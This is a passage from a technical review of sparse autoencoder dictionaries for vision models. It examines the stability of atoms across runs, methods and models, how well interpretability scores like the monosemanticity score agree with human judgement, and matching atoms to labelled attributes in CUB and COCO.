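An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere. Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE to keep them near the data. They first run k-means on the embeddings to get a set of centroids, each the average of a cluster of similar embeddings. In their main experiments there were 32,000. With the centroids as the rows of a matrix C, and with atoms as rows too, the dictionary is

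$$D = WC+\Lambda .$$

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of centroids. For instance, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the centroids (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the atom (0.25, 0.75). In the relaxed version, Λ shifts each atom by at most δ from that average. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed. The constraint applies only to the dictionary, so it works with TopK or any other encoder.

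This keeps atoms close to real embeddings. On average, a relaxed archetypal atom has a cosine of 0.94 with the nearest embedding, compared with 0.45 for a TopK atom. Fel and colleagues consider this a strength, since a direction far from all data may not affect anything in the model. But the linear representation hypothesis does not predict such closeness. If an embedding is the sum of eight perpendicular concepts of equal strength, its cosine with each of them is only 0.35. An atom that is very close to a real embedding may represent a typical patch, with all its concepts, rather than a single concept.

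Fel and colleagues also prove that two archetypal dictionaries with m atoms, trained on the same data matrix A, differ by at most 2√m‖A‖, but this bound doesn't explain why the dictionaries agree. Each atom is a weighted average of embeddings, so it is no longer than the longest embedding, which is no longer than ‖A‖. Two atoms therefore differ by at most 2‖A‖, so any two such dictionaries satisfy the bound, however little they have in common.

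### A shared starting point

The high stability could come from the constraint or from something else the runs share. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, examined the public code. It computes the centroids once and uses them in every run. It initializes Λ to zero and W so that each atom equals one centroid. All runs therefore start with the same atoms, and their stability is 1 before training. The encoder weights still vary between runs, but they affect the atoms only through training. The TopK SAEs in the comparison started from different random atoms.

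Brzozowski and Chung separated the two explanations by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting centroids but no constraint. They used Fel and colleagues' published example, which has DINOv2 patch embeddings from images of rabbits. The table shows Brzozowski and Chung's distances converted to stability.

| Dictionary | Starting atoms | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | Random | 0.57 | 57.3% |
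| Archetypal SAE | Shared centroids | 0.76 | 54.2% |
| TopK SAE | Shared centroids | 0.93 | 57.0% |

Starting every run from the same dictionary was enough to produce high stability, and adding the constraint reduced it. When dictionaries start out the same and change little during training, they end with similar atoms. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it is not evidence that the model's embeddings lead different runs to the same atoms.

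To test for that, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts and measured the distance between runs as one minus the cosine with the nearest atom. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. The constraint made runs converge on the same atoms more slowly, even though the archetypal runs still shared one set of centroids. This test used a small language model, Pythia-160M, and the ablation on DINOv2 used a single image class. How archetypal SAEs with independent starts would behave on all of ImageNet is therefore still unknown, and it can't be determined from the 0.93 that Fel and colleagues report.

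Similarity among the atoms may also raise the score. Stable rank measures how evenly a dictionary spreads over its directions:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_2^2},$$

the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part that lies along their single strongest direction. A value of 5.9 means that 17% of the total lies along one direction, against 0.7% for the TopK SAE. If the atoms all lean the same way along it, two unrelated ones have an average cosine of up to about 0.17.

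Brzozowski and Chung found a likely source of this shared direction. The DINOv2 centroids had an average cosine of 0.30 with one another, which fell to zero once they subtracted the mean embedding. Fel and colleagues describe such a correction in their paper, but the public code does not apply it. But a baseline of 0.17 or 0.30 is far below 0.93, so similarity among the atoms can explain only part of the agreement. Effective rank, another of Fel and colleagues' measures, reflects all directions and differs much less (310 against 372). This suggests that the archetypal atoms share one strong direction but otherwise vary widely.

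### Common atoms and rare ones

Differences between common and rare atoms also can't be seen in averages over a whole dictionary. Researchers at the Kempner Institute trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on image and text embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting a sequence piece by piece. They repeated the SAE training for SigLIP 2 with five seeds, and stability was only 0.16.

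An atom's energy is its average weight over the dataset. The top 512 atoms by energy had about 99% of the total weight and a stability of 0.92. Together, these figures imply that the other 3,584 atoms had an average stability of at most about 0.05, which is no better than chance.

Common atoms, such as those for "red" and "two women", reappear when training is repeated, while rare ones mostly do not. Some rare atoms still make sense to people, including ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, so an atom can look coherent and fail to reappear. This is expected when a concept is real but rare, because a concept that appears in only a handful of images has little effect on the total reconstruction error. The difference between coherence and repeatability matters for safety work because the conditions that engineers most want to find in a model may be unusual.

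Some atoms in the stable core may be less informative than they seem. The highest-energy atoms often distinguish images from text almost perfectly, and image and text embeddings each lie in their own narrow cone. An atom along the axis of the image cone would appear in every training run, but it might indicate only that the input is an image.

The Kempner researchers also varied the training data across seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. For SigLIP 2, SigLIP and CLIP, the high-energy atoms stayed in similar regions of a two-dimensional map, while the balance of rare atoms changed with the mixture. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because atoms can occupy similar regions of the map without matching one by one.

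### Whether matched atoms have the same effect

Two atoms can point the same way and still be active on different patches, because the encoder determines when each is active. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing matched atoms. Li subtracted one atom's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the matching atom from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

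Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using the ReLU function and an L1 penalty, and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting.

| Setting | Active atoms per token | Pairs that passed | Atoms that passed with all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, layer 6, 6,144 atoms | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 atoms | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2-B, layer 11, 3,072 atoms | 76 | 70% | 58% |

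No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained atoms, or when the second SAE had random atoms, so the passes are not coincidences. Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 atoms at layer 11 of DINOv2 lowered the share that passed from 70% to 41%.

Cosine can be a misleading measure of stability. As a check, Li copied each SAE, kept all its atoms and reassigned the encoder rows that determine when they are active. Every atom then had a cosine of exactly 1 with its partner, so stability would be perfect by that measure, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

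Li also derived a cheaper comparison, which looks only at what the two atoms add to the tokens at the layer itself. The relative error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho ,$$

where c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ is the cosine between their lists of weights over all patches, and r is the ratio of the lengths of those lists. With the best possible r, this equals 1 − c²ρ². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Atoms with a cosine of 0.54, the TopK average on DINOv2, could not meet this standard even if they were active on exactly the same patches. Applied to Li's pairs, the cheaper comparison gave the wrong answer about the output for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

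The failures might be due to feature splitting, where one atom in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second. Li allowed for this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's atoms to the first atom's contribution. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting and from 304 to 345 in the worst.

The result for layer 6 is hard to generalise. The SAE uses 552 atoms for a token of length 768, which is not sparse in the sense that the linear representation hypothesis requires, and Li trained it on only 4,000 images. The low figure may reflect a poor dictionary more than a lack of stable units in that layer. At layer 11, where the codes were sparser, most matched atoms in the smaller dictionary had nearly the same effect.

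### Different algorithms

Agreement between two algorithms would be stronger evidence than agreement between two seeds, because different methods are less likely to make the same mistakes. Valentin and colleagues compared DB-KSVD with a TopK SAE on DINOv2 CLS tokens, using other measures as well as reconstruction. Both dictionaries had 4,096 atoms, and matching pursuit computed the codes for both, so only the atoms differed. The results for k = 32 were as follows.

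| Model | Method | Variance explained | Probing | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | DB-KSVD | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.802 |
| DINOv2-B | SAE | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2-S | DB-KSVD | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| DINOv2-S | SAE | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.723 |

The probing score is the average accuracy of classifiers that each detect one ImageNet class from the weight of a single atom. The interpretability score measures how well a generated description of an atom predicts which images activate it.

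The two methods' scores on DINOv2-B are close, but each score is an average, and two dictionaries with no atoms in common could have the same averages. Valentin and colleagues did not pair the atoms of the two methods, although they could have done so with the stability measure.

Some results suggest that DB-KSVD and the SAE learn different atoms. The SAE was better at probing in every comparison, but its lead shrank when the classifier could use five atoms instead of one, so DB-KSVD may more often spread a class over several atoms. About half of DB-KSVD's non-zero weights were negative, compared with about 5% of the SAE's, so many DB-KSVD atoms contribute positively to some embeddings and negatively to others.

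### Different models

A concept that several vision transformers share would be less likely to come from the training of any one of them. Their embeddings can differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the coordinates are unrelated, so a direct cosine between atoms of two models is meaningless. Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and others introduced in 2025, solve this by training one code for several models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) describes the procedure, in which each model has its own encoder and dictionary. At every training step, a randomly chosen model's encoder computes the code, and every dictionary is trained to reconstruct its own model's embedding from it. As a result, atom 17 in one dictionary corresponds to atom 17 in the others, although they are different vectors.

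Zhu and Luo's gated-bottleneck SAE goes further and separates shared atoms from private ones. A fixed random matrix first converts each model's embeddings to a common length, and one encoder computes a code z for all of them. A learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each position in the code, then divides the weights between a shared dictionary and a private one for model i:

$$\hat y_i=D^{\text{shared}}(g\odot z_i)+D_i^{\text{private}}\big((1-g)\odot z_i\big).$$

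The symbol ⊙ means element-wise multiplication. One part of the loss pushes each gate value towards 0 or 1. Another encourages different models to produce similar shared codes for the same image, and a third encourages good reconstruction from the shared atoms alone.

For a supervised ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the full system explained 60% of the variance and the shared dictionary alone explained 54%. This doesn't show that the models share 54% of their concepts, because the loss rewards use of the shared dictionary, and reconstruction would be just as good if each model used a separate third of the shared atoms.

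Two of Zhu and Luo's other results address that possibility. Embeddings rebuilt from the shared dictionary were far better than those of earlier methods for finding the same image across models. This task requires the models to use shared atoms in similar ways. The shared dictionary also explained about half the variance of embeddings from CLIP, which was not used in training. The CLIP result is more independent because no loss rewarded agreement with CLIP, but it measures only reconstruction. Training a separate SAE on each model and matching their atoms by the images that activate them would test more directly whether the models learn the same concepts without such a loss.

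## What people and automated judges see in an atom

Two training runs can produce the same atom even if it means nothing to people. To test whether people can interpret an atom, researchers show them the images that activate it or use automated scores meant to predict their judgments.

### Neurons against sparse directions

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with dictionary atoms in ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks of an older design than the vision transformer. An earlier version appeared as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron or atom, nine that barely activate it, and two query images. The participant had to pick the query image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

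For each of the same 80 neurons, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, used CRAFT to factorise the layer's activations on those images into ten atoms, and kept the atom that was most often the strongest.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with atoms |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

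Colin and colleagues designed the second experiment to correct a flaw in the first. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the others show dogs, a participant can pick the fish without noticing the scales that activate the neuron. They therefore chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, or from broader categories where necessary. The advantage of atoms grew, although the researchers judged from looking at the trials that the correction only partly worked.

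If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, the results of the second experiment imply that they recognised it in 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for atoms. Atoms have a clear advantage, but people could already make sense of many neurons.

It is uncertain how well this result carries over to SAEs on vision transformers, because each small dictionary came only from images that activate one neuron, whereas an SAE learns thousands of atoms from all the images at once. Atoms that were easier to recognise were not clearly more important to the model. The 2024 version reported that atoms contributed more to the network's decisions, but the revised analysis found no significant difference in ResNet50 and a small one in VGG16.

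### The monosemanticity score

People cannot inspect every atom in a large dictionary. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore proposed a score that needs no labels. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the atom:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

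Here a_n is the atom's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and s_nm is the cosine between the embeddings of images n and m. These embeddings come from a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2.

Suppose two koala photos have a similarity of 0.8, and a car photo has a similarity of 0 to both. An atom with activations of 1 and 0.5 on the koalas and 0 on the car scores 0.8. If its activation on the car rises to 0.5, the score falls to 0.32, because pairs that include the car make up 60% of the total weight.

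The paper describes the score as a weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. In the example, the printed formula gives 0.13 for both atoms, so it doesn't penalise the car. Pach and colleagues report scores of 1.00, which are consistent only with the weighted average, because the printed formula could give 1.00 only if all the images in the dataset fully activated the atom and had the same embedding direction.

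In a test of the score against human judgement, 71 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared 1,000 pairs of image grids. Each grid held the 16 images that most activated one unit, either an original CLIP neuron or an SAE atom from CLIP or SigLIP. Three workers judged each pair, choosing the grid whose images looked more similar and focused on one thing. The majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time, assuming score differences of every size between 0 and 0.9 are equally common.

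Agreement between people and the score rose from 56% for pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1 to more than 93% for pairs that differed by over 0.8. Most comparisons within a dictionary are between atoms with similar scores. For example, the scores of Matryoshka atoms on CLIP's last layer had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.19, so two random atoms would often differ by less than 0.2, where agreement was only 56 to 66%. The score can therefore separate very coherent atoms from very mixed ones, but it poorly predicts which of two ordinary atoms people would prefer.

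### Why neurons score so low

Pach and colleagues found that the best original neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE atoms scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even in a dictionary no larger than the layer, about 90% of atoms scored higher than the neurons.

The best atoms are atypical, however. On CLIP's last layer, the average Matryoshka atom scored 0.16 in the smallest dictionary, 0.23 in one 4 times that size, and 0.13 in one 64 times that size, although the best atom in the largest dictionary scored 1.00. A larger dictionary is more likely to include an atom with an extreme score. An atom that is active on only two nearly identical photos would also score about 1.00.

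The neurons' low scores come partly from the formula. A neuron has positive and negative values, so rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 puts an ordinary image near the middle instead of at zero. Almost every pair of images then has substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of all the images, whatever the neuron responds to. That would explain why the neurons' scores hardly varied, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of about 0.0003.

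*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same effect in embeddings of locations on Earth. Raw dimensions and PCA components scored no higher than a feature that is equally active everywhere, while SAEs whose atoms stayed fixed during training reached much of the score of SAEs with trained atoms. Colin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using strongly activating images for both neurons and atoms, and found a gap of only 4 to 9 percentage points.

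The choice of image encoder also changes the scores. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for a DINOv3 model. An atom that responds to random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. When Pach and colleagues used CLIP as the encoder, the original neurons averaged 0.48 and SAE atoms mostly scored 0.52 to 0.63, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.01 and 1.00.

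*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) measured the baseline directly by shuffling the encoder's embeddings among the images and recomputing each atom's score. Active atoms scored substantially higher with the correct embeddings, so their images were more alike than chance would explain.

Filus and Pokuciński instead avoided external encoders. They defined the similarity of two images as the number of atoms active in both, divided by the number active in either, and averaged this over pairs of images that activate the atom being scored. For example, if atoms 1, 2 and 3 are active in one image and atoms 2, 3 and 4 in another, the similarity is 0.5. In one of their examples, an atom that responded to animals, textures, boats and food had a higher monosemanticity score (about 0.3) than a less mixed atom, but a lower score on their own measure (0.05).

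This measure is circular because it scores each atom using the other atoms in the same dictionary. If several atoms respond to both cats and cars, images of cats and cars will share many atoms and count as similar.

### Coherent atoms that score badly

Images can also share a concept without being similar overall. An atom for stripes could respond to photos of zebras, shirts and road crossings. A viewer would see the stripes at once, but an encoder that mainly represents objects would give the photos dissimilar embeddings. The score therefore favours atoms for narrow categories over atoms for colours, textures or general concepts.

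One of Pach and colleagues' experiments shows this preference. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on photos of plants and animals, and sized its five groups of atoms to match levels of biological classification, from kingdoms to families. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first, most general group to 0.24 in the last. An atom that covers all birds might be clear to a biologist and still score lower than one that covers a single family of birds.

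The effect of sparsity fits the same explanation. In an SAE that used about one atom per image, the average atom scored 0.37, but the reconstruction explained only 31% of the variance. With 50 atoms per image, the average score fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 75%. Using one atom per image amounts to sorting images into groups of similar images, much as k-means does. This is useful, but under the linear representation hypothesis an image contains several concepts at once.

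These limits also complicate comparisons between images and text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.492 for image input and 0.869 for text input at the same layer of a model that handles both. It suggests that single-concept atoms are inherently harder to learn for images. That may be right, but a higher baseline similarity between texts would also produce a gap.

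### Predicting an atom's activity from a description

Chiaburu and colleagues tested the descriptions they generated from captions by using them to predict where atoms are active. They adapted this automated interpretability score from language models to images in five steps:

1. They trained an SAE on patch embeddings from DINOv2, SigLIP or a supervised ViT.
2. LLaVA 1.5, a model that handles images and text, captioned each square of a 4 by 4 grid.
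3. The language model Gemma described the atom's concept from the captions and activations for five of its top ten images.
4. Gemma then received this description and the captions for ten other images, and predicted the activation in each of their 160 squares. Five of these were the rest of the atom's top ten and five were random.
5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

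A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the true activations. Shuffling the captions reduced the average from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on a real connection between captions and activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma with people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two atoms, one for tree branches and one for water. They described each atom from five images, then predicted its activation in each square of ten more images. Six of the 20 test images had no activation in any square, which left 14 for the comparison. Gemma's and the participants' image-level scores on those 14 had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

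This is weak support for the method, even apart from the wide interval. The study shows that Gemma and people tend to find the same images easy or hard, but not whether a low score identifies an atom that people would find incoherent, because both atoms represented obvious concepts that Gemma and most participants identified. Gemma also outscored the average participant on both atoms (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), so a high automated score doesn't guarantee that people could predict equally well.

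### Accurate reconstruction with low scores

Chiaburu and colleagues then scored three kinds of SAE on three models and three datasets. Every dictionary had 12,288 atoms. They excluded atoms that were active too rarely and scored the 200 with the highest average activation among the rest. This table averages each kind's scores over the nine pairs of model and dataset.

| Kind of SAE | Active atoms per patch | Variance explained | Automated score | Monosemanticity score |
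|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | About 6,150 | 93–99% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | About 2,440 | 90–99% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 89–99% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Automated scores for individual combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although reconstruction was good for all of them. This supports the paper's main point that accurate reconstruction doesn't make atoms interpretable.

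The results are less informative about the sparse hypothesis itself. DINOv2-S embeddings have 384 dimensions, but the ReLU SAE used about 6,150 atoms per embedding and the TopK SAE about 2,440, so these codes are not sparse in any useful sense. Only the matching pursuit SAEs used fewer atoms than dimensions, and they had the highest average score.

The ReLU dictionaries also had oddly constant coherence, at 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both of the other models on all three datasets. Random directions would give about 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. Identical values on different data suggest that training never moved the most similar pair of atoms, and perhaps moved few of the others. With thousands of atoms active at once, an encoder could reconstruct embeddings well from almost random directions. If that happened here, the average score of 0.26 is weak evidence about learned concepts.

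The datasets were also small, with at most about 20,000 images for 12,288 atoms. That leaves few examples of rare concepts, so better-trained dictionaries might do better.

A low score can also come from the captions or from Gemma. LLaVA described only textures, shapes and colours, and the resulting explanations mostly used generic words. On the same set of atoms, the average score ranged from 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma to 0.35 with a larger one.

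### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation (at least 0.6 in absolute value) among the automated score, the monosemanticity score, reconstruction and several structural measures. Only sparsity, coherence and the distance of atoms from real embeddings correlated strongly with one another, and two of those three correlations had the opposite sign from the one the researchers expected. For instance, sparser codes came with more coherent dictionaries, whereas the linear representation hypothesis pairs sparse codes with low coherence.

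A simpler possible explanation for the missing correlation between the two interpretability scores is that Chiaburu and colleagues computed the monosemanticity score with the printed formula, which divides by the number of pairs. An atom active on few images gets a low score under this formula, however similar those images are. In the table, the monosemanticity score falls with the number of active atoms, from 0.040 to 0.006, as expected with this formula. The formula could also explain why the original DINOv2 dimensions had a higher monosemanticity score than SAE atoms on bird photos (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower automated score (0.28 against 0.35).

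The correlations also compare averages for 27 combinations of SAE, model and dataset, so they largely reflect differences between the three kinds of SAE. They don't show whether atoms with coherent images also have more accurate descriptions than other atoms in the same dictionary, which would be more useful to know when choosing atoms to trust.

### How top images can mislead

Most of these tests rely on top images, so they can miss an atom's weaker response to a second concept. Suppose an atom is active on 300 cat photos, with an average rescaled activation of 0.75, and on 200 car photos, with an average of 0.3. If two cats or two cars have a similarity of 0.6 and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0, the atom's monosemanticity score is 0.40, compared with 0.6 for an atom active only on cats. The cars lower the score because it is computed from every image, but participants in the user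 study saw only the top 16, which could all show cats. The score may therefore have been right in some of the cases where participants disagreed with it.

Chiaburu and colleagues' test has a similar gap. It uses top images and random ones, and a random image rarely activates a sparse atom. A description that separates the cats from unrelated photos could score well even if it doesn't mention the cars.

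Top images also cannot show whether a description is too broad. If an atom responds only to koalas, the description "animals" fits every one of its top images, although most images of animals don't activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that rating top images measures only recall, the share of strong activations that the description covers. It does not measure how many other images fit the description without activating the atom.

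*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example of a "dog" atom that might represent dogs in general, one breed, or an action. If its top images all show running labradors, they fit all three descriptions. Photos of sleeping labradors and running horses would help distinguish between the descriptions, but a display of top images includes such photos only if they activate the atom strongly.

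Testing on top images can also hide how little a description adds. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had a model use descriptions to predict neurons' activations on some of their top 20 images. For visual neurons, descriptions based on other top images scored 0.160, compared with 0.140 for descriptions based on five random images.

A better test is to show people images from the whole range of activations. In the 2023 language-model study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the researchers rated 162 features using examples from across the range. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for vision models that measures the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described concept across all images. The correlation is lower when a description is too broad or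 misses weaker activations.

Asking three people about every image would be expensive, at about $600 for a single description. Rater errors also matter more when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their raters were wrong 13% of the time. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 images contain a koala, one rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

They cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 in two ways. They sampled more of the images where the activation is strong and SigLIP detects the concept, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They also combined several people's answers using the estimated error rate.

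Linear Explanations produced the best neuron descriptions for two vision models. It describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. Neurons with several meanings would produce this result. The same test would work for SAE atoms. If a single concept described them as well as a weighted sum did, that would be much stronger evidence that the atoms are monosemantic than a grid of similar photos.

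## Matching atoms to labelled attributes

Annotators have labelled the concepts in many image datasets, so researchers can also test atoms without asking anyone to interpret them. An atom that stands for "striped belly" should be active on photos labelled with a striped belly and inactive on the rest. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed version of this test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and added a second test with edited images.

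The experiments used CUB, whose bird photographs are labelled for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, whose everyday scenes are labelled for 80 kinds of object. TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs were trained on the CLS tokens of a large CLIP model and of DINOv2-S, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 atoms. All except JumpReLU used 32 active atoms per image, roughly the number of attributes in an average CUB photo.

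### One atom per attribute

Klotz and colleagues counted an atom as active on an image if its weight was above zero. For each attribute, they compared these yes-or-no values with the labels and kept the atom with the highest F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

TP is the number of labelled images on which the atom is active, FP is the number of unlabelled images on which it is active, and FN is the number of labelled images on which it is inactive. The matching score is the average over all attributes.

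F1 ignores images where the atom is inactive and the label is absent, which matters for rare concepts. If an atom is active on 1% of images and an attribute is present in a different 1%, the two match on 98% of images, but F1 is zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 such measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels or adding as many false ones. A useful measure should fall in both cases. Deleting labels noticeably lowered accuracy for only 24% of neurons, and adding false labels never lowered recall. F1 fell for 94% of neurons in the first test and nearly 100% in the second, and was one of five measures to pass.

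Reducing weights to yes or no loses some information. In the same paper, correlation, which uses the full activations, was better than F1 at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones (0.88 against 0.81). Klotz and colleagues discard the strengths deliberately because, in their view, an atom that represents different concepts at different strengths has not separated them well enough. They also tried a version of matching pursuit that uses the actual weights. It did about as well on COCO with small and moderate dictionaries, but its scores on CUB were close to those of an untrained SAE.

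### Coalitions of atoms

One atom per attribute is a harsh test if the SAE has split the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore also matched each attribute to a coalition, a small group of atoms that counts as active whenever any member is. Suppose ten photos include four with striped bellies, numbers 1 to 4, and a dictionary has these three atoms:

| Atom | Active on photos | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
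| A: striped bellies of sparrows | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B: striped bellies of woodpeckers | 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| C: stripes anywhere on a bird | 1 to 7 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

F0.5 is a version of F1 that penalises false alarms more than misses. A coalition needs this preference, because a later atom can fill in a miss but cannot remove a false alarm. The search works as follows:

1. Choose the atom with the highest F0.5, here A.
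2. Remove the photos it covers from the target, which leaves 3 and 4.
3. Choose the atom that best fits the remaining target. B scores 0.71 and C only 0.33, because photos 1 and 2 now count against C.
4. Keep the new atom only if it raises the F1 of the whole coalition. A and B together are active on photos 1 to 5, so F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.89.
5. Stop when an addition no longer helps or the coalition reaches its maximum size, usually three.

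If the search had chosen atoms by F1 instead, it would have picked C first. C covers all four labelled photos, so none would remain to match and the search would stop at an F1 of 0.73.

This procedure can match a concept that the dictionary divides into subtypes, but not one that it builds from parts. Klotz and colleagues introduce the problem with a different split of "striped belly", into one atom for stripes and another for the belly region. Suppose the stripes atom is active on photos 1 to 7 and the belly atom on photos 1 to 4 and 8 to 10. They are active together only on photos 1 to 4, the correct ones, so requiring both would give a perfect match. But the search counts a photo if either atom is active, which includes all ten photos and gives an F1 of 0.57, lower than either atom alone. (The printed formula for the matching score requires all atoms to be active, but the algorithm and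 the rest of the paper use "any".) An SAE that represents stripes and bellies separately can therefore get a low score, even though the linear representation hypothesis predicts such reusable parts.

Coalition size gives a rough measure of splitting. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 atoms per attribute for a TopK SAE on CUB, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. These counts may overstate the splitting, because any improvement in F1, however small, is enough to add another atom. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a stricter rule from research on language models, which counts an extra atom as evidence of splitting only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. The absorption of general atoms into more specific ones must be measured separately. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in language-model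 SAEs, rising with dictionary size and sparsity.

### Untrained SAEs and random activations

Choosing the best atom from thousands gives good matches by chance. Suppose an attribute is present in 10 of 1,000 photos, and each atom is active on 10 photos picked at random. The average F1 is 0.01. The best of 128 such atoms is usually active on one labelled photo, for an F1 of 0.1. The best of 4,096 is almost certainly active on at least two, for an F1 of at least 0.2. A larger dictionary therefore scores higher even if it has learned nothing.

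Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with untrained SAEs, whose weights are random. The untrained SAEs' matching scores rose steadily with dictionary size for both models and both datasets. To correct for this, they matched an untrained SAE of the same size in the same way and subtracted its score from the trained SAE's.

They also tested the measures on untrained SAEs and purely random activations. Their matching scores dropped clearly in both conditions, but the monosemanticity score, averaged over all atoms, hardly changed on either dataset. FMS, which trains a predictor to relate atoms to attributes, showed the same weakness on CUB but not on COCO. CKNNA, which measures whether neighbouring images in the embedding space remain neighbours after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

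The likely reason is that an untrained SAE still receives embeddings from a trained model. CLIP gives similar images similar embeddings, so even a random direction tends to be active on groups of similar images. A coherent group of images can therefore come from CLIP alone, even if the SAE has learned nothing.

SAEs trained with some parts fixed at random values are a stronger baseline than untrained ones. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the atoms or their activation patterns at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test that edits embeddings. Li also trained SAEs with fixed random atoms, on layer 6 of DINOv2. These left 18.5% of the variance unexplained, against 10.5% for ordinary SAEs, even though they used about twice as many active atoms. Klotz and colleagues found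 that trained SAEs match labels better than untrained ones, but they did not test partly trained SAEs, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the atoms.

A different control randomises the model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can get description scores close to those for trained transformers. Probing distinguishes trained from random models better. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained model's embeddings and 84% on a random model's. An equivalent test for CUB would run the photos through an untrained vision transformer. Colours might be partly recoverable from its embeddings, in which case a match with "yellow throat" would be weak evidence of what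 CLIP had learned.

### Edited images

An atom can match an attribute well above chance because it responds to something that often appears with the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one labelled concept. For synCUB, they used the image editor Flux2 to change one attribute of a bird, such as its belly pattern from solid to striped, while keeping its pose and background. For synCOCO, they used Flux2 to remove every instance of one kind of object from a scene, because adding objects would often have produced implausible scenes.

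| Dataset | Pairs generated | Pairs kept | Concepts edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| synCUB | 3,063 | 2,933 | 43 |
| synCOCO | 9,000 | 2,534 | 79 |
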